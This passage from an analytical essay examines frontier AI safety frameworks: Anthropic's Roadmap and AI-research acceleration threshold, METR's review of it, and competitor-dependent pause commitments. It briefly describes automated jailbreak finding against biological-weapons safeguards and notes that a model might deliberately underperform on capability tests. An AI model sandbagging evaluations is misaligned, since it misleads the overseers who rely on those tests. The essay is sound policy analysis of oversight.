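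OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the plan, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The four years would have run until mid-2027, so nobody can say whether the technical forecast was right. The plan failed because it also depended on OpenAI keeping the team together and supplying what it needed.

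Even if OpenAI had kept its computing pledge in full, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grew. OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. The computing power used to train frontier models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, by the estimate Anthropic used. If OpenAI's total had grown at the same rate, the pledged amount would have been only about 1% of it after two years. The share could have been larger, because a company's total need not grow as fast as its largest training runs.

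Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, begun in February 2026, sets goals with deadlines. The deadlines are shorter than Superalignment's, and most of the goals are much narrower. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and dates, which makes the goals unusually easy to check.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data retention affects safety | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
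| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed by April 2 |
| Work out what a research environment under extreme security would need | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Anthropic considered it met as of July 8 |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Completed on time |
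| Systematically check models and training data against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved; retired October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the people in its bug bounty program | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic finished the last of these almost three months early, although it had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching it. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and compared it with the best human submissions to bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. The comparison covered eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of Anthropic's safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

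This is good evidence that AI progress can shorten the time needed for some safety work, which Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on. But finding jailbreaks is well suited to automation, because a computer can make many attempts and quickly check whether they work. Guarding buildings and changing how thousands of employees use computers will likely take longer. Anthropic also chose the test and judged the result. Beating bounty hunters does not show that the safeguards would hold against a determined state.

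Other goals did not go as planned. Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security in May so that the same people could work on more basic improvements. It retired the constitution goal after a review of its training data found nothing that its existing checks had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. These may have been good decisions, but they show that a date on the Roadmap is a weak guarantee. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside review, counted keeping a Roadmap among the soft commitments that seem to matter most, but described the Roadmap itself as mostly very high level, with some good details and some aspirational goals on long timelines.

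The greatest difficulty is with a security goal that Anthropic may need to meet before its target date. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its broadest security goal, a large set of improvements across the company, has a target date of July 1, 2027. Two other major goals, on automated investigation of attacks and close monitoring of its AI development, are due on January 1, 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems arrive. But if they arrive at the early end of its forecast, the monitoring will be ready with little time to spare and the main security work could be several months late.

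Anthropic is aware of the time pressure. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated computer networks, one of the strongest protections against theft, would be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has also promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either proposals for how governments could target the pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against them. It made this promise because it thinks automated research could make AI progress too fast for safety measures to keep up.

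### Would a developer notice the danger in time?

Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025, and think the developers are far too confident on this point. Their main objection is that a test can show only the minimum a model can do. Someone may later get more out of the same model with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. They argue that developers still treat a low score as the most the model can do.

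They apply the same objection to testing intervals. OpenAI's doubling rule was supposed to catch every significant change in capability, but nobody knows how often a developer must test to do that. A model that grew by half since its last test could already have gained a dangerous ability, and the rule would not require another test. DeepMind's alert threshold has a similar weakness, since it helps only if the model reaches it before becoming dangerous.

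Collman and colleagues want developers to publish figures for the total risk they expect to create, the chance that a test misses a dangerous capability, the reliability of their safeguards, and the remaining risk they would accept. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

Anthropic could point out that its 2025 rule required the company to show that a model was safe enough, so the rule didn't depend on anyone seeing the danger. Anthropic predicted a "substantial period" in the zone of ambiguity, and when that happened in biology, it activated the stronger protections without proof that they were necessary. Under its 2023 policy, if a model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Collman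 and colleagues say that every framework fails to allow adequately for such errors. That is too sweeping if they mean that none makes a serious attempt.

Shah and colleagues found that sudden jumps on individual tasks are rare, which also supports the developers' testing intervals, but only those measured in effective compute.

The defense has two more serious limits, and the critique holds on both. Requiring proof of safety protects only against dangers the developer has thought to test for. Collman and colleagues give the example of highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. The requirement also fails if a model's low scores are convincing but wrong, because the developer will then believe it has proven the model safe.

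Whether developers should publish numbers is harder to settle. Anthropic removed its buffer because it could not justify a precise figure, and an invented probability of catastrophe would be even harder to justify. Collman and colleagues argue that a rough guess is better than none, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2% chance. They are right, at least about testing schedules. Developers cannot tell from a rough growth rate whether a model is dangerous, but they can use it to calculate that a six-month interval and a month of testing needed a buffer of about eightfold, larger than the sixfold buffer Anthropic had just removed.

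## A threshold defined against a normal rate of progress

Developers usually need a growth rate only to decide when to test. For automated AI research, Anthropic built the growth rate into the threshold. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its normal pace because AI systems are doing much of the research. To apply this rule, Anthropic has to estimate the normal pace. It may also count acceleration that it only expects, and in November 2026 it decided on that basis that it had met the threshold.

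Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. It gives AI research special weight because faster progress there could quickly bring on the other dangers in its policy, such as new biological weapons.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute.

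The 2025 policy set the threshold for the higher level at two years of average progress within one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold. Projected increases counted as well as observed ones, so the threshold already included a forecast.

A fixed period in the past has one advantage as a baseline, which is that nobody can change it later. But the estimate was rough. Using the 12-fold rate, which excludes gains made after the main training run, would lower the threshold from roughly 1,200-fold growth to 144-fold.

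Since the rewrite of February 2026 (version 3.0), the threshold has covered research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. Anthropic still tests only for AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and easiest to assess. In April, version 3.1 changed how Anthropic would decide whether it had met the threshold. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to bring the text closer to what it had meant. It revised the threshold again in July, in version 3.4, after its staff found a case that the text did not settle. By July, Anthropic had conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something it could measure.

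### What the current text requires

Anthropic's current policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. This depends only on what the models can do, so it needs no baseline.

The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to make as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline rate. This progress must be in aggregate capabilities, so a leap in programming alone would not count.

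Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. To meet the threshold, progress must be double the higher of these two rates. This guards against a false alarm when progress recovers from a slow period.

The doubling must also plausibly be due substantially to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, more computing power or generally better productivity. This is a weak requirement, because Anthropic doesn't have to think automation is the most likely explanation. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so a one-time jump isn't enough.

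The words "observe or expect" mean that Anthropic can meet the threshold before the doubling appears in its results. The policy does not specify how far off the expected doubling can be or how confident Anthropic must be. Read literally, the policy would cover a doubling that Anthropic expected in 2030, though Anthropic presumably means something sooner.

Even a doubling that Anthropic had already measured would not be enough by itself, because the condition about further acceleration is also a forecast.

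### The arithmetic of a doubled pace

The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the baseline rate. When developers express progress as yearly growth in effective compute, the formula is:

acceleration factor = ln(observed yearly scale-up) / ln(baseline yearly scale-up)

The threshold is 2. The ratio uses logarithms because growth compounds, so doubling the pace squares the yearly scale-up. In the policy's example, growth is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace, and ln 81 / ln 9 = 2.

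The table below is an illustration with invented figures. It holds the observed scale-up at 65-fold and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline yearly scale-up | Scale-up needed to reach a factor of 2 | Acceleration factor at 65-fold | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.3 | Yes |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 1.9 | No |
| 12-fold | 144-fold | 1.7 | No |

The same year of progress counts as a doubling in the first row but not in the others. The differences between these baselines are small compared with the gap between Anthropic's 2025 estimates of 12 and 35. With a baseline of 35, 65-fold growth would give a factor of only 1.2.

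### Why researchers must speed up far more than progress does

Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra has analyzed how much the two might differ.

If computation keeps growing threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, better algorithms would have to contribute a 27-fold gain instead of the usual threefold one to reach 81-fold overall. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times the normal pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates the multiple at about 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

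Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor *L* and computing power for experiments *C* matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If *C* stays the same, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the amount of labor needed over time. Cotra estimates that it would take around ten times as much labor, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

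The result depends heavily on the square root. If the pace depended on the cube root of labor instead, tripling the pace would take 27 times the labor.

Reports of more productive staff are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has met the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter measure. Under it, a fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for its technical staff being able to do four hours' work in every hour. The piece considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

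*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up from their best internal model at about twelvefold on average. That is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling requires, but it came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

The July 2026 revision arose from a case in which AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold. It reasoned that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue without the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

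The two baselines can give opposite answers in such a case. These examples are also invented:

| Situation | Past rate | Expected rate without AI | Observed rate | Factor against the past | Factor against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 9-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hiring and computing power grow quickly, and AI helps somewhat | 9-fold | 20-fold | 81-fold | 2.0 | 1.5 |
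| AI accounts for the whole speed-up | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the last case passes both tests. In the first case, AI does half the work of keeping progress going, but a chart of past progress would show nothing unusual.

The ruling makes sense if Anthropic wants to detect an explosion in capabilities. Its weakness is that it assumes whatever is slowing progress will continue to do so. If a chip shortage had been masking AI's contribution to research, progress would suddenly accelerate when the shortage ended, and the company might have little warning. It would also already depend heavily on AI systems for its research, which creates oversight problems. The other route to the threshold covers this dependence only once models could replace the entire research staff.

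It is also harder to compare against what progress would have been without AI. Past progress is at least on record, but nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 if its researchers had worked without Claude.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company judged the risk from automated research to be low, but with noticeably less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored so high on these tests that they could no longer measure further progress.

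Anthropic said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, and that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

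The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

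METR was right about the wording. With a baseline of ninefold growth a year, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to about 76-fold growth a year. Lowering the baseline from 9 to 8.7 would raise the factor to 2, and nobody knows the normal rate of AI progress that precisely. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

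Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found a related problem when it reviewed the February Risk Report. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's independent assessment, the second review it published on November 5, covered Anthropic's pace in October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

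The data included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates when most employees gained access to them. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

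Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. The ratio of the two rates is an acceleration factor.

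| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR said most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the data do not clearly favor 1.9 over a figure much closer to 1. To explain the lower result with all developers' models, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

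Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe.

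The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic made without much AI help. METR's baseline differs slightly from this. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. If the fastest sustained progress had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

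METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It thought AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but said it was substantially uncertain about this. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest of these.

Months earlier, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had considered rival explanations for that spring's rapid progress. One was that Anthropic had built a much larger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, suggesting it was about five times as large. A company can make that kind of leap only occasionally, so if this explanation were right, progress would have slowed again afterwards. METR's finding about training computation is evidence against this explanation, at least for the period METR studied.

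The 80% estimate matters because the policy's second baseline is the pace of progress without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and the current pace would be only about 1.7 times that. This is a rough calculation from an uncertain guess, but it shows that a company could double its past pace without doubling the pace it would have had without AI.

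Whether that rules out meeting the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. If Anthropic's "expected" rate allows for all the hiring and spending that took place, then 1.7 is too low. But the policy also requires only that the doubling be "substantially" due to automation, which suggests that Anthropic meant to leave room for other causes. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable if the comparison is with past progress, but much less secure if it is with what progress would have been without AI.

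METR could publish its main conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

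### Three versions of a share prospectus

Anthropic announced its decision about the threshold in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. It filed the prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". In the second, it added that this had already happened to it.

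Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the second version also included a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models. At that point Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its own successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

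Eight days later, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It removed the statement that it had not designated any current model, and said it was still assessing the data and working out what the decision implied.

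Anthropic's latest public model at the time was Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card bears the date November 9, one day earlier. In it, Anthropic said that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the prospectus, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

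They fit less well with the rest of the policy, which attaches some duties to individual models. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, it classifies the model as "highly capable". It must then get at least one outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and some promises that depend on its rivals' behavior may also apply. In November, however, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold as a company, based on future models. The policy does not make clear whether that decision triggers the duties for highly capable models or whether they apply only once Anthropic names a particular model.

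Most of the other safeguards that the policy links to this threshold, such as ambitious security research and close monitoring of Anthropic's AI development, were already goals on the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The decision therefore added few new obligations. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said in the system card that it planned to publish more soon about acceleration trends. Its next regular Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

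### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the danger

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also compared AI progress with past rates, but with different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. The "High" level measures how much a model helps researchers, not the pace of progress. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

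The "Critical" level has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first, which OpenAI called a leading indicator, is a superhuman AI research scientist. The second, which it called a lagging indicator, is a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set two levels. A model reaches the first if it can speed up AI development, or already has, to a rate substantially faster than that of 2020 to 2024. DeepMind gave a doubling of the rate as an example. A model reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

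| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the pace of progress | Expected rate without much AI help, and fastest sustained rate without it | 2024 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" faster, for example 2 times |
| Can the pace test be met before the speed-up happens? | Yes, if Anthropic expects it | No, it must last several months | Yes, if a model is able to cause it |
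| Test based on ability | Replace all research scientists and engineers | Superhuman AI research scientist | Automate any team working on AI |

OpenAI's and DeepMind's baselines use fixed dates, as Anthropic's did in 2025, so outsiders who disagree about the pace of progress in 2024 are at least judging the same year. Anthropic's present baseline suits its purpose better because it tries to separate the effect of AI from everything else, but it depends much more on Anthropic's judgment.

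OpenAI's pace test sets a much higher bar. If progress were running at five times its normal rate, AI would advance by more than a year's worth of ordinary progress during the months OpenAI needed to confirm the speedup. OpenAI could get an earlier warning at the Critical level only by recognizing that it had built a superhuman research scientist.

### Acting on expectations or waiting for measurements

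The best argument for including expectations is that measurements come late. A benchmark score reflects research that the company has already done, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". When progress is twice as fast as normal, a company that waits a month for data makes two months of normal progress in the meantime. METR had a full year of data after October 2025, in which Anthropic may have made as much progress as it would have in two years at its old pace. The confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule that required proof of a doubling would not have been triggered.

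People without inside information also had trouble predicting the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A company that can see its next models in training has a better basis for a forecast, and it would be odd for the company to leave what it knows out of its safety policy.

The objection is that outsiders cannot check such a forecast. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but the redactions kept it from publishing them. Without a date or a number, nobody can later tell whether the forecast was wrong.

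Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge from outside. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a possible risk early, and it may benefit if investors hear that its research is accelerating. Neither motive means the forecast was insincere.

Measurements would not remove the problem, because Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence about past progress. Even with the data, METR could not settle whether the company had crossed the threshold in July. Much of that dispute was about baselines and causes, which better benchmark scores would not resolve.

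On balance, Anthropic is right to include expected progress in the threshold. Because the policy's wording is "observe or expect", a forecast can lead the company to act sooner, but the company must still act on any doubling it has measured. Acting too early may waste some effort, but acting too late could leave the company unprepared for much faster progress.

Secrecy does more harm when a company has such an expectation and does not disclose it. In August, Anthropic told the public that acceleration was below a factor of 2, but said in its private report that the true figure could plausibly be higher. It announced almost three months later that it had met the threshold. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the decision already was, and could not have learned this without outside review.

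## What developers assume their rivals will do

Anthropic's decision that it had met its threshold for AI research also affects promises that depend on its competitors. Two of its strongest commitments apply only to a model past that threshold, and only if rivals are well behind or are taking strong precautions themselves. To write competitor clauses like these, a developer has to guess what its rivals would do if it held back.

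### How an emergency exit became the default

When METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it recommended a competitor clause because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. The clause would let a developer keep building more powerful models if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

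Anthropic's first clause, in September 2023, was narrower. Under that clause, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" if AI would help stop it. One example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research group GovAI).

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover rivals that weren't malicious. It could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in that situation. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and to press the US government to act.

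Both versions started from strict safeguards. Anthropic reversed this in its February 2026 rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might weaken if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite made security at RAND's SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also stopped describing its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which many readers had understood as a promise to pause.

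Anthropic has still committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, publishing Risk Reports and keeping a Roadmap regardless of what its rivals do. Williams and Freund note it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 policy, it needed evidence about them to relax its rules, so the strict rules stayed in place without it, but now it needs evidence to tighten them. AI companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so Anthropic will often have little evidence.

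Anthropic now states the forecast behind the rule. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The older policy depended on a more hopeful forecast. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, admitting that the company had expected better conditions for policy and coordination by now.

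### Three promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic set out three scenarios in Appendix A of its policy, which remains part of version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. ("Highly capable" again means past the AI research threshold.)

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
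| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

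To apply the first promise, Anthropic would have to show that something will not happen soon at companies whose research it cannot see, and it doesn't define "soon". The second promise fails if even one rival is careless, or is careful but secretive. The third is much easier to apply, because a rival may publish its safeguard. This promise covers models of any capability and is the only one of the three that never requires a delay.

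Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks a convincing safety argument. Anthropic thinks it is in roughly that kind of race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest leap (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic would therefore struggle to show clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model. Even if its November decision satisfies the first half of the first scenario, the promise to delay probably doesn't apply.

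Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often not have enough information to know which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgment. Since April 2026 it has also said it may pause in other circumstances. Karnofsky expected the appendix to do little good or harm, and saw it mainly as a way to signal intentions. He opposed a stricter promise, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that rivals were taking precautions. He thought such evidence was so hard to get that the company could end up in a costly pause that nobody thought wise.

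### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta allow for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

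OpenAI's clause needs less forecasting than Anthropic's 2024 clause did, because OpenAI must wait for a rival to act, while Anthropic could respond to a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also sets a minimum standard, though that standard would be low if the rival were very careless. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.

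OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which a project with a 30% chance in each year would meet (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

Under its conditional promise to stop competing with a rival, OpenAI would judge the rival's chances, its values and whether it was ahead. In March 2025 Anthropic forecast powerful AI within about two years. If OpenAI had believed that forecast, and thought Anthropic both careful and ahead, the promise would have given it a reason to stop competing. OpenAI kept competing, which it could do without breaking the promise if it doubted any of the three.

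Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In its February 2025 framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month also depends on rivals, though less obviously. Its highest risk threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic outcomes. If a competitor's model could already enable that outcome, Meta's would not do so uniquely, and the threshold would not apply.

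### The arithmetic of a pause

All of these provisions involve marginal risk, which is the risk a developer's models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. A company that thinks this way asks whether the world would be safer without its model, rather than whether the model is dangerous, and the answer depends on what everyone else would do.

A small model shows how much depends on that. Suppose a pause removes risk *a* from the developer's own models. If rivals do not follow, it adds risk *b*, because less careful companies take the lead. If *p* is the chance that they do not follow, then:

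change in total risk = *p* × *b* − *a*

The pause lowers total risk when *p* is less than *a*/*b*. The next table uses invented figures of 2 percentage points for *a* and 5 for *b*, so the break-even point is 40%.

| Chance that rivals do not follow | Change in total risk from pausing | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 point | Pause |
| 40% | None | Either |
| 60% | +1 point | Continue |
| 80% | +2 points | Continue |

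Two executives who agree about how dangerous their models are could still choose opposite policies if one expects rivals to follow their company's lead and the other doesn't.

RogerDearnaley made a similar argument with different numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if another company takes its place. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. If a general halt would remove the risk entirely, *a* is 20 points and *b* is 40, so Anthropic should pause only if the others are more likely than not to stop too.

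Another commenter guessed that Amodei would put the risk at under 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first. With *a* at 1 point and *b* still at 40, the break-even point falls to 2.5%, and Anthropic would have to be almost certain that others would follow. So the decision also depends on how much safer a company thinks it is than its competitors, which few companies can judge impartially.

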